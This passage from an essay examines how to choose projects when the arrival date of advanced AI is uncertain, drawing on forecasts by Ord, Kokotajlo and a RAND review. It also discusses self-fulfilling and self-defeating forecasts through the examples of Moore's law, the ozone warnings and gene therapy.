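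How much value a project loses if advanced AI arrives early depends on what the project consists of. Suppose the health agency thinks that AI able to design vaccines within days might arrive before the agency finishes any of its projects. The vaccine for the forecast virus family would then add almost nothing. The platform might keep 80 per cent of its value, because much of the money goes into factories and trial sites that people would still need. If p is the chance of this happening, the expected values are 52.5 × (1 − p) for the vaccine and 45 × (1 − 0.2p) for the platform. The platform is the better choice once p is above about 0.17, so a one-in-five chance of early AI would change the agency's decision.

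### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters disagree about the date partly because they are predicting different events. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that nobody should plan around a single date. It quotes estimates from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the forecaster Ege Erdil, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also regularly revise their forecasts, as in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, takes two further medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

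| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does | 2032 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
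| Erdil | AI can do all remote work | 2045 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines have taken over all human labour | 2116 |

The researchers' two medians are 69 years apart, although the events sound similar. Some of the gap is reasonable, since companies may take a long time to adopt a machine that can do a job. But Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. A funder who hears that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will arrive in a certain year therefore needs to ask which event the speaker means, and whether that event would make the funder's own projects late or unnecessary. For this reason, Ord set his threshold at the point after which plans that have not yet produced results are likely to be badly disrupted.

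Most forecasts have moved earlier. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. But individual forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Then, in the first quarter of 2026, he moved his date for the replacement of software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update from the AI Futures Project shortened the group's timelines slightly again. Most of these forecasts have changed in less time than it takes to finish a doctorate, so a student who followed each revision might change subject several times without finishing anything.

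No one has a record of successfully forecasting AGI, because it has not arrived and no forecast of its date has come due. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. In Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord quotes, the most likely year for AI to match top experts is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have happened by then. His 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's range is three to a hundred years. Ord fears that an official who hears "four years" will understand "between three and five", and will dismiss the subject if nothing has happened by then.

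### The arithmetic of lead time

Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term. It gives a 28 per cent chance that AI reaches expert level during the present term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after, and 24 per cent after that. We can use these figures to work out how much better a slow project must be to justify the wait.

Let F(t) be the chance that advanced AI has arrived by date t. If a project delivers its benefits at t and is worthless if AI comes first, it keeps its value with probability 1 − F(t). To have the same expected value as a project that delivers its benefits immediately, it must deliver 1 / (1 − F(t)) times as much.

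| The work pays off | AI has already arrived | The work is in time | Value needed to match work that pays at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| End of this term (January 2029) | 28% | 72% | 1.4 times |
| End of the next term (January 2033) | 63% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| End of the term after that (January 2037) | 76% | 24% | 4.2 times |

These multiples are smaller than the alarming dates might suggest. Kokotajlo is among the best-known believers in early AI, yet on his figures a project that takes almost seven years is still worth choosing if it would do three times as much good as a quick one. Projects often differ by more than that. (He has moved some of his dates earlier since, which would raise the multiples somewhat.)

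The multiples are smaller still for people who expect advanced AI later. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, so it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value and has to be only 1.25 times as valuable as work with an immediate effect. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a book begun in early 2026 has a little under a half chance of being in time, so it would have to be slightly more than twice as valuable. Their medians are eight years apart, but Ord and Kokotajlo would advise an author differently only if the book were between 1.25 and about two times as valuable as the alternative.

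The table counts late work as worthless, which usually understates its value. If a project keeps 30 per cent of its value when AI arrives first, the expected share of its value for a January 2033 payoff rises from 0.37 to about 0.56 (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.3), and the multiple falls from 2.7 to 1.8. The delay between an AI system being able to do something and changing the world matters even more. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord suggests that even an extremely intelligent system might need from six months to twenty years to become competent in a senior job, depending on the job. Suppose a project stays useful for four years after AI reaches expert level. Work that pays off in January 2033 is then in time unless AI reached that level before January 2029, so its chance of being in time rises from 37 to 72 per cent and it needs to be only 1.4 times as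 good.

Quick work can lose its value too. Advice written for the companies and officials in charge today may be of little use in 2035. A quick project that helps only if AI arrives before January 2033 has a 63 per cent chance of mattering. A slow project that starts to help on that date has a 37 per cent chance, so it must be 1.7 times as good to be equally worthwhile. It would have to be 2.7 times as good if the quick project helped whenever AI arrived.

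### Planning for an early arrival

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky proposed "nearcasting", which means planning for advanced AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. One version of the assumption is that companies will develop transformative AI soon, with methods like those they already use. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, divides the idea into questions about what such a near future would look like, what people in it could usefully do, and how the real world is likely to differ.

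Karnofsky imagined a company whose leaders expect to build a transformative system within about a year. They can delay its release by six to 24 months for safety without a rival overtaking them. Planners can ask what the company should do with those months, which safety tests it would want and who could check the results. They can use the answers to identify work that people can start now. The same questions are much harder to answer for a company thirty years from now, because nobody knows what its systems will be like.

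Karnofsky offered this as a scenario, not a forecast. He expected the real transition to be less abrupt than his example, in which the world goes from near-normal to unrecognisable in a very short time. But he thought the early scenario deserved more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would have the least time to think once events began, and the few who had prepared might make the most difference.

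Stein-Perlman gives further reasons for putting extra weight on early dates. The near future is easier to foresee and influence, and fewer people are working on AI now than will be by 2040. A strategist who plans for 2030 can also start planning for 2040 later, with better information, if advanced AI hasn't arrived by 2030.

Strategists call the difference that work would make in a given future its *leverage*. To include it, we multiply the probability of each future by the leverage of work in that future before comparing projects. If work is worth three times as much when AI arrives during the present term, the weights are 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 for this term and 0.35, 0.13 and 0.24 for the later periods, for a total of 1.56. Work that becomes useful in January 2029 keeps 0.72 of the 1.56, so it has to be about 2.2 times as good as immediate work. Work that becomes useful in January 2033 has to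 be 4.2 times as good.

The factor of three is invented, and early dates may not even have higher leverage. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor agree that planners should consider both probability and leverage. But in the forum version of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, they argue that the usual case for early dates misses major considerations on the other side. If help were instead worth twice as much when AI arrives after the present term, the multiples would drop to about 1.2 and 2.3. MacAskill and Taylor describe their note as rough and their confidence as limited, which seems right because nobody has found a way to measure leverage.

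A planner who considers only the early scenario also repeats the mistake of the British pandemic planners, who prepared for a single scenario, influenza. Karnofsky replies that nearcasting is only a starting point, and that the planner should then ask how other futures differ. Some defenders of early planning add that preparations for an early arrival mostly remain useful if AI comes late, whereas slow projects are useless if it comes early. This is a good argument for general tools such as safety tests, but a weaker one for political work, because a campaigner who tells ministers that AI will transform the world by 2028 may lose their trust if it does not.

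### Planning for every date

Ord wants people to plan across the whole distribution of possible dates. He warns officials against believing whichever credible date suits them and against waiting to act until the experts agree. The experts may well still disagree when AI begins to transform the world, and by then only crude and hasty measures will be left.

He accepts the case for insuring against an early arrival of advanced AI and thinks governments do too little of it. But he complains that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond insurance and begun to bet on early dates, though he admits he does not know how they divide their effort.

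If advanced AI arrives later, it would also arrive in a different world, which changes which plans look sensible. By 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms further on. A financial crash may have removed the companies that now lead, and unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular. China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry since American export restrictions began in 2022. Ord concludes that people should be more open to ideas that would fail in today's politics and less eager to win over whoever is in power now. The same reasoning counts against following AI news every day, since much of it will be out of date by the time a slow project produces results.

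Ord's main argument is that slow projects can grow. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that they have achieved thousands of times what he could have alone. About ten years ago the political scientist Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. A penalty of 1.4 or 2.7 is small compared with growth on this scale.

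But Ord picked these successes in hindsight, and most new organisations and fields do not grow like this. Suppose that 1 new organisation in 100 achieves 1,000 times as much as a quick project and the other 99 achieve nothing. The expected multiple is 10, and a 37 per cent chance of being in time reduces it to 3.7, so founding an organisation is still the better choice. If only 1 in 500 succeeds, the expected multiple is 2, and the same 37 per cent chance reduces it to 0.74, so the quick project is better. A founder would therefore learn more from a good estimate of how often such ventures succeed than from a more exact date for AI. Nobody seems to have estimated this success rate for the kinds of project that Ord recommends.

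Ord also concedes that work on AI safety is scarcer now than it will be later, and that this can be a stronger reason against slow projects than the risk of finishing too late. Taking both into account, he guesses that someone whose best option needs five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. This leaves much to individual judgement, but it contradicts the advice, common among people who expect advanced AI soon, to take on nothing that needs more than a year or two.

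In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that such advice appeals to people because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made five years of their work obsolete, and they choose to avoid that feeling. He considers this reasoning, which resembles minimax regret, a mistake. His objection applies more strongly to a funder with a hundred grants than to a person with one career.

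Individuals need not plan for every possible date. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about broad timelines but expects different people to specialise in different dates. Even if they all hold the same forecast, staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates, while people still at school should think more about later ones. A sixteen-year-old can do little before 2029, so a plan that assumes advanced AI by then gives her almost nothing to work on.

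### Leaving work for later AI

Some AI strategy researchers ask whether work on each topic can wait. They expect AI to make strategy research far cheaper. The world may be able to do a hundred times as much of it as today, perhaps in about five years and probably between 1.5 and 15 years from now. Most of what a person adds to a topic now will then be a tiny part of the total, so people should work on questions that bear on decisions that must be made before then.

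This changes the ranking of topics considerably. Questions such as how to divide up distant galaxies, or which laws should govern relations between humans and superintelligent machines, may be extremely important, but later researchers can study them with the help of AI. Work on how to stop someone from using fairly capable AI to seize power in the next few years cannot wait, and neither can decisions that will be hard to reverse, such as which habits and rules governments adopt for early AI systems. The researchers also make room for clarifying basic concepts, which could help AI do the later work well, and for a brief first look at the postponed topics in case they have misjudged what can wait.

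They are sceptical of backcasting from very late stages. Reasoning back to the present from a world long after the arrival of superintelligence would mean going through several periods about which we know almost nothing, each with a vast number of possible choices, and they doubt that anyone could trust the result. The earlier five-step calculation supports this doubt, and in that case the agency at least knew what the steps were. They prefer to look only a little beyond the early period and ask what state the world should be in when it ends.

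The plan depends on AI producing useful research in time for the decisions that need it. But AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy or politics. The company with the best system might keep it for its own purposes. Politicians might need years to get used to an idea, so an answer produced a month before a decision would be no use to them. The researchers reply that research tools are an obvious thing to build and that people will want them, so they treat timely help as the normal case. They accept that it is not certain, and the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can be more than 90 per cent sure that help will come in time for a given topic.

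### Dividing effort between topics

Critics of this view have shown that even a high chance of AI help does not justify abandoning a topic. Their argument assumes that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the effort spent on a topic adds the same amount of value. Let wᵢ be the importance of topic i, pᵢ the chance that human work on it will still matter, and xᵢ the total effort it receives. With a total effort of X to divide, the best portfolio is the one with the largest sum of

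wᵢ × pᵢ × ln(xᵢ).

One more unit of effort on topic i adds about wᵢpᵢ / xᵢ. If this were higher for one topic than for another, the community could gain by moving effort between them, so in the best portfolio it is the same for all. Effort is then proportional to importance times the chance of still mattering:

xᵢ = X × wᵢpᵢ / (sum of wₖpₖ over all topics).

Suppose three topics are equally important, and the chances that human work on them will still matter are 100, 50 and 10 per cent. Dividing 16 units of effort in proportion to these chances gives the topics 10, 5 and 1 units. The marginal values are then 1/10, 0.5/5 and 0.1/1, which all equal 0.1. Even the topic that AI will very probably take over gets a sixteenth of the effort, and it would get more if it were more important than the others.

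Effort in the formula means everyone's effort, including work already done. If others have put 10 units into the first topic, 2 into the second and 1 into the third, a funder with the last 3 units should give them all to the second. Two funders who agree on every probability can therefore be right to make quite different grants, provided each knows what the other has funded.

The split also depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If value grows with the square root of effort instead of its logarithm, effort should be proportional to the square of wᵢpᵢ, and the same 16 units divide into about 12.7, 3.2 and 0.1. If returns don't diminish at all, all 16 units go to the first topic. People who compare causes in this way often assume logarithmic returns, but this may be wrong. A topic may also need a minimum effort before it produces anything. One unit may then be wasted, and the funder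 should choose between giving the topic more and giving it none.

Another simplification is that AI either contributes nothing or makes the human work irrelevant. Early human work might, for instance, determine which questions the AI systems pursue, in which case the chance that it still matters is higher than the chance that AI fails to help. Stein-Perlman makes a similar point about planning for particular dates, noting that little research is fully effective in some futures and useless in the rest.

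### Tying plans to events

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI the way military planners treat contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have grave consequences and would require a great deal from them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials prepare in the same way for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives early, and keep reviewing the evidence rather than settling on one date.

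The RAND team separsates measures that would help on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The first group includes government staff who understand AI, the ability to test new systems, and forums in which countries can coordinate. The second includes strict safety rules that must take effect soon and a policy of waiting to see what happens to jobs. The team asks officials to state which dates the policies in the second group assume, so that others can tell when an assumption has failed.

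They also match the timing of a policy to its subject:

- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, before companies release them, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- Support for research, computing and training should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- Help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the programmes for it years in advance.

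The advice on research support is the least convincing. Research programmes are slow, so lead time matters to them. An official who gave AI a 63 per cent chance of reaching expert level by January 2033 would have good reason to prefer research that will be useful sooner, or that AI could not easily redo. Sarma and colleagues are right that a budget should not swing with every new forecast, but keeping the total steady does not settle how to divide the money.

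The team suggest fairly concrete triggers for officials to reconsider any plan that assumes a late arrival: AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or they substantially automate more than half of AI research. But the team also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any single one. People argue about what a threshold means once a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could describe in advance.

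Officials can follow both pieces of advice if reaching a threshold obliges them to hold a review but leaves the outcome open. This is a weaker commitment than the Thames plan, in which a given rise in sea level determines the height of the wall, and officials could still make the excuses that signposts were meant to prevent. A government could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand who will conduct the review and when they must publish it.

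Sarma and colleagues concede that most of the institutions and research they propose would come too late on the shortest timelines. They recommend starting anyway, because they think being unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. They also present the opposing argument that badly designed early rules can protect large companies from small ones and discourage useful research, and that these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never made. Large language models wrote most of the report's prose, while the researchers directed the work and checked the sources. The report surveys existing arguments and offers no new evidence that its advice works.

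### Has any of these approaches chosen better work?

There is no good evidence that one of these approaches selects better projects than another. AI has not yet transformed the world in Ord's sense, so nobody can check which preparations were in time. No one appears to have compared funders who planned for early dates with funders who planned for all of them, and Delaney lists even the current division of effort between timelines as an interesting topic to study.

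The nearest thing to a test comes from a few projects that people feared they were starting too late. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. It came out in time, and he often meets people who say it led them into their present work. Afterwards he decided there was no time for another book, and he now thinks he gave that concern too much weight. His experience shows that expecting AGI soon can put people off slow work that would have succeeded. But transformative AI still has not arrived, so anyone who started a five-year project in those years would have finished before it. We therefore cannot infer from his success whether the risk of AI arriving first was 5 per cent or 50.

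Karnofsky hoped that planners who repeated the nearcasting exercise every few years would learn from how their conclusions changed. Repeating it would show whether the advice is stable, but not whether it is correct. A funder could learn more by recording which current proposals each approach would accept, then asking independent reviewers five years later which proposals had proved useful. Ord's forecast implies about a 1 in 5 chance that the reviewers' findings would come too late to help.

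## What happens when a vision changes the future it describes?

People hear forecasts and visions that concern them and change what they do, whereas nothing the Environment Agency publishes about the sea at Southend will change how fast it rises. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton named one result of such reactions the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly repeats Merton's example of a bank that collapses because enough customers expect it to and take out their money.

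Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if nobody worries and a 90 per cent chance if everyone is certain that it will fail. In between, let the chance be 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the probability that a trusted forecaster announces. A forecaster who studies the accounts and announces 0.1 raises the true chance to 0.18. Only a forecast of 0.5 is still correct once people have heard it, because 0.5 is the solution to q = 0.1 + 0.8q. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists as long as the public's response has no sudden jumps. But the forecast of 0.5 depends as much on how the bank's customers react to the announcement as on the bank's accounts.

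### How a promise becomes a requirement

Scholars in the sociology of expectations study this effect in science and technology. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, call expectations "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains this to mean that people who picture a certain future start doing things, such as investing, that help bring it about.

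Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, worked out how this happens in the early 1990s. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, summarise the process as a cycle of promises and requirements. With some explanation added, it runs as follows:

1. Researchers or companies make a broad promise about what a technology could do.
2. Funders and partners turn the promise into specific functions that the technology must perform.
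3. These requirements define a project with its own money, which for a time does not have to compete with finished products.
4. The results lead to a more exact promise, and the cycle begins again.

The gap between the promise and the work may narrow with each round, though Borup and Konrad note that it does not always.

A promise can also bind people who never made it. Joly describes how European governments fear falling behind in new technologies because they believe latecomers will find no place left. After a promise is made in California, a ministry in Paris may feel it has to fund the same field, and may do so without judging the field on its merits.

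Money raised under a new label can fund existing research. Borup and Konrad describe "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term that gathered existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Some of that work would presumably have continued under its old names, so spending under the new label overstates what the promise of nanotechnology achieved.

Formal exercises such as the Japanese Delphi surveys produce only some of these expectations. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out that people in science and technology also share them informally. This makes agreement among experts harder to interpret. Two thousand respondents who name the same promising field may have reached that view independently, or they may all have heard the same promises.

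### Moore's law as a roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Fairchild and later of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for at least ten years. According to Mollick (2006), Moore based this on five data points and an argument about cost. Adding components to a chip made each one cheaper, until the chip grew so large that flaws in the silicon ruined too many chips. Better manufacturing raised that limit every year. Moore's forecast of 65,000 components per chip by 1975 proved quite accurate.

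In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to about two years. He later said he doubted anyone was planning a business around this version, so it was still an ordinary forecast then.

Moore's law turned from a forecast into a plan because chipmakers depend on other companies. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, explains that Intel could keep to the law only if its suppliers developed new materials and machines in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up a national and then an international roadmap, which fixed the direction and pace of development. Suppliers could look up the requirements their machines would have to meet by a given year, including some that nobody yet knew how to meet.

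Companies can have reason to follow an industry roadmap because they expect others to follow it. Suppose a chipmaker and an equipment maker can each prepare for the next generation of chips in two years or in three. Each gains 10 if both choose two years, 8 if both choose three, and nothing if they choose differently. If a respected roadmap sets the interval at two years, each does best to follow it, because each expects the other to. A roadmap that set the interval at three years would come true in the same way, but each company would gain 8 instead of 10. A roadmap's success therefore doesn't prove that it set the best pace.

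How far the law drove the industry is open to dispute. van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes Moore as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* likewise describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy that was never inevitable and that engineers had to keep fulfilling. Mollick gives more weight to foreign competition, which pressed chipmakers to keep up the pace whatever Moore had said. The two explanations are compatible, since a company afraid of its rivals has good reason to want its suppliers ready on time. We can't tell how much the roadmap added, because there is no version of the 1990s without it to compare. It certainly had limits, and the 2007 edition sharply lowered its forecasts of chip speed because agreeing on a target had not solved the problem of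 heat.

Sceptics add that the law looks accurate partly because people kept changing it. The versions differ greatly over ten years:

| Version | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore in 1965 | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| A common popular version | 18 months | 102 times |
| Moore in 1975 | 2 years | 32 times |
| Memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s, as Mollick measured them | 26 months | 25 times |

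Moore also left chips from 1965 to 1968 off his graph because none came close to what manufacturers could have built. That was reasonable for a graph of what was possible, but in 1977 his business partner Robert Noyce reprinted it in two widely read articles as a record of chips in general. Anyone who wants to judge how accurate Moore's law was must therefore choose a version of it and a set of chips, and can get nearly any result by picking the right ones.

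### When a warning prevents the harm

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without those limits and found that it would lose about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. If the ozone layer is still in place in 2065, people could easily conclude that the chemists had exaggerated.

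Joly cites climate change as the current example of a feared future that shapes what people do. The arithmetic is like that of the bank, except that a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts, and announcing a probability of q lowers that chance to 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecaster who announces 0.9 lowers it to 0.18 and will probably look foolish. One who announces 0.5 will be exactly right, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the disaster will be almost three times as likely as under the first forecast. Judges who reward only accuracy would prefer the second forecaster.

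The health agency could face the same problem. Suppose it funds the vaccine, the forecast virus appears, and doctors vaccinate quickly enough to stop the outbreak in one town. An auditor who looks back after twenty years will find no epidemic and use the third column of the payoff table to credit the vaccine with 5 points, although it may have been worth most of the 100.

When a forecast may change the outcome it predicts, forecasters can make it easier to judge by giving two probabilities, one if nobody acts and one if people follow their advice. Only one of these conditions can occur, so the probability for the other has to be checked with a model or by comparison with places that ignored the warning. Ozone chemistry is understood well enough for a model to be convincing, but few forecasts about societies are based on comparable knowledge.

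This can be abused, because anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can claim to have prevented it. The claim is credible only if people changed their behaviour after the warning, early enough and by enough to explain the result. Molina and Rowland meet this condition, but someone who predicted a famine in a country that then changed nothing can't take credit when the famine doesn't come.

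### What later success proves

If money follows a vision, the favoured option gets better partly because people are paying to improve it. Joly draws on the economist Brian Arthur to list reasons why an early lead can grow: costs fall as production rises, users learn, other technologies adapt to fit, and some products become more useful as more people own them. The neglected alternatives become what Joly calls "dead options".

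Joly's example is farming, where molecular biologists promised in the 1980s that genetically modified crops would help to end world hunger and presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little room for improvement. He cites research by Vanloqueren and Baret (2009), who found that investment in modified crops had shut out agro-ecology, which tries to raise yields by managing the whole ecosystem of a farm. Nobody knows what agro-ecology would have achieved with equal funding. The success of a modified crop therefore does not show that it was the best use of the money, but the lack of evidence also weakens the case for agro-ecology.

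We can calculate how little a success may prove. Suppose the health agency has decided on a vaccine platform and must choose between two designs. A famous vision favours one of them, but the agency has no idea whether it is the better one, so it puts the chance at 0.5. With full funding, the better design works 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 70 per cent. The agency funds the favoured design, and it works. The chance that this was the better design is now

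0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.5625,

or about 56 per cent. Ten years of work and a working platform have told the agency almost nothing about its choice.

Now suppose the agency splits the money, and that half funding gives the better design a 0.6 chance of working and the worse one a 0.3 chance. If only the favoured design works, the chance that it is the better one rises to 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 78 per cent. But the chance of ending up with at least one working platform falls from 80 to 72 per cent. An agency that needs one platform and will never choose again should probably not split the money, whereas one that will fund such designs for decades may find the comparison worth the added risk.

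### Promise and disappointment in gene therapy

Gene therapy, which treats disease by changing a patient's genes, went through one of the best-documented cycles of this kind. Doctors began the first approved trial in 1990. By late 1995 American regulators had approved more than 100 trials, and the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field. That December, a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky told the NIH that no trial had definitely shown a benefit to patients, and criticised researchers and their sponsors for overselling their results.

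Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. By 2003, doctors in Paris had reported leukaemia in two boys whose immune systems they had repaired with gene therapy. According to Joly, gene therapy's failure led public authorities to reconsider the promise of biotechnology as a whole. European regulators did not approve their first gene therapy until 2012, and American regulators did not approve theirs until 2017, 27 years after the first trial.

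Brown, who studies biotechnology, describes people in the field as constantly swinging between hype and disappointment. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, considers early hype often "vastly disproportionate" to what eventually happens. Both descriptions fit the 1990s well, but the promise was not false, and someone judging it in 2003 would have reached a quite different verdict from someone judging it in 2017. A funder would have been wrong more about how long the work would take than about its direction.

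Some exaggeration may be unavoidable. *A Sociology of Expectations* observes that promises matter most where investment has to continue before anyone can demonstrate a product's value. A scientist who had honestly promised a treatment in 27 years might have received no money. But the same work records that failed expectations have severely damaged the credibility of professions and companies. This damage also hurts researchers in neighbouring fields who made no promises.

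### Whose vision counts?

If visions direct money, it matters who writes them. Vervoort, van Haasbergen and Beaudoin (2025), in *Visioning and societal transformation*, cite a 2025 book by Maarten Hajer and Jeroen Oomen for the claim that mainstream visions only strengthen present systems and drown out visions that would change those systems. The chip roadmaps give this some support. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* concludes that Intel's skilful management of the roadmaps reinforced its competitiveness and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. A company whose promising technology did not fit the schedule would have found the suppliers busy with other work.

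The main reply is that people cannot do anything large together without a shared picture of where they are going. In *Visions and visioning in foresight activities*, Jørgensen and Grosu (2007) list functions that visions can serve, drawn from Smith and colleagues (2005). A vision can map the plausible options, define the problems to solve, give partners a common target, tie a group together and attract outside money. Moore's suppliers needed most of these. But Smith and colleagues also note that a vision specifies whom to leave out as well as whom to include, so the same vision that coordinates some people excludes others.

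A shared vision does not guarantee coordination either. Jørgensen and Grosu examined eight national foresight exercises in Europe and found that three had an effect on society. One affected research, another legislation, and the third a national training system. In some cases, the contact between groups that had never worked together seemed to matter more than the vision they wrote.

The dispute is about how much people have to agree on. A country needs one railway gauge, but it can try out several kinds of train. The need for coordination justifies common standards and dates for the parts that must fit together, but not cutting off every rival to the favoured technology. Vervoort and colleagues describe a project on food and climate that supports this view, because its participants coordinated without first settling on a single future. For ten years its staff brought together organisations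 in seven regions of the world to explore several futures for food, and by the end several countries had changed national policies as a result.

Hajer and Oomen's claim is also hard to test, because a vision may dominate for good reasons. Moore acknowledged that his position let him know about developments in the industry a year or two before most people, which made his vision both more powerful and more accurate. Critics of the powerful have blind spots too. Vervoort and colleagues, who want more radical visions, warn that processes meant to widen the range of futures people consider often narrow it, because the organisers overlook their own assumptions and power.

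### When an "if" becomes a fact

In 2004 an American official told a conference that nanotechnology might feed the hungry, let the blind see and repair the environment, and that any attempt to halt it would therefore be unethical. Joly quotes the speech as an example of how promoters turn a promise into a moral duty. The duty applies today, although the benefits used to justify it are only possible.

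The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked this form of argument in his essay *If and Then* (2007), mainly criticizing ethicists who debated brain implants and greatly extended lives. They would begin with a possibility ("if we could one day connect brains to computers") and then present a consequence as urgent ("then we must decide now who may have the connection"). In doing so, they dropped the "if" and treated an improbable future as a present problem. Nordmann thought that ethical attention was scarce and that such debates wasted it on implausible futures while real developments went unexamined. The debates also made the technology look more credible than it was, so even its critics ended up promoting it.

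In terms of the payoff table, the mistake is to treat a small probability as if it were 1. Suppose a visionary project has a 1 per cent chance of being feasible and would be worth 1,000 points if it were. Its expected value is 10, well below the vaccine's 52.5. Someone who forgets the "if" will compare 1,000 with 52.5 and think the project is obviously better.

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that critics were wrong to target speculation. She argued that people should put their effort where it protects or creates the most value, and that an unlikely future may deserve attention if enough depends on it. By the same numbers, the visionary project overtakes the vaccine once it has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being feasible, which supports her argument. She also argued that a ban on speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Armin Grunwald, a German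 philosopher of technology, has suggested that speculative debates can be useful as exploration because they clarify what people mean by words such as "health" and "enhancement", provided nobody mistakes them for policy advice.

Nordmann is right about the pattern of argument, and Roache is right that a low probability does not settle the matter. Their remaining disagreement is often over whether the probability is 1 or 5 per cent, which hardly anyone can estimate for a technology that does not exist. This uncertainty favours Nordmann's position when the speculative project is expensive, because its advocates can always pick the higher figure, but favours Roache's when they ask only for a few months of a philosopher's time.

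### Examining a vision before using it

In *Vision Assessment* (2000), a collection they edited, Grunwald and the Dutch political scientist John Grin proposed a way to examine a vision before anyone uses it to judge present work. The assessor first separates the vision's factual claims from its claims about what people ought to want, which promoters tend to mix. The assessor then asks how good the evidence is for the factual claims, whether others share the values, and who gains if the vision spreads. In later work Grunwald added the task of advising politicians and the public on how to deal with the vision.

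Suppose a company tells the health agency that its platform could protect the whole country within months of any new virus appearing. It claims that the platform is worth 80 points in either kind of epidemic, not 60. The expected value would then be 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, and the platform would beat the vaccine. An assessor might proceed like this:

- **Facts.** Laboratory results support the 60 points. The other 20 depend on factories that nobody has agreed to build. The platform overtakes the vaccine only if it reaches about 71 points, so a little over half of the extra benefit has to be real.
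- **Values.** The company measures success by how fast everyone gets a vaccine. Some citizens may care more about protecting the old first, or about research that pays off in quiet years.
- **Interests.** The company gains from a contract whether or not the factories follow.

The agency should also ask whether its own decision would make the claim true. If investors will build the factories once the agency backs the platform, the promise of 80 points is self-fulfilling and legitimate. But the agency should then count the public money needed to attract those investors as a cost of the platform, and ask what the vaccine could achieve with the same support.

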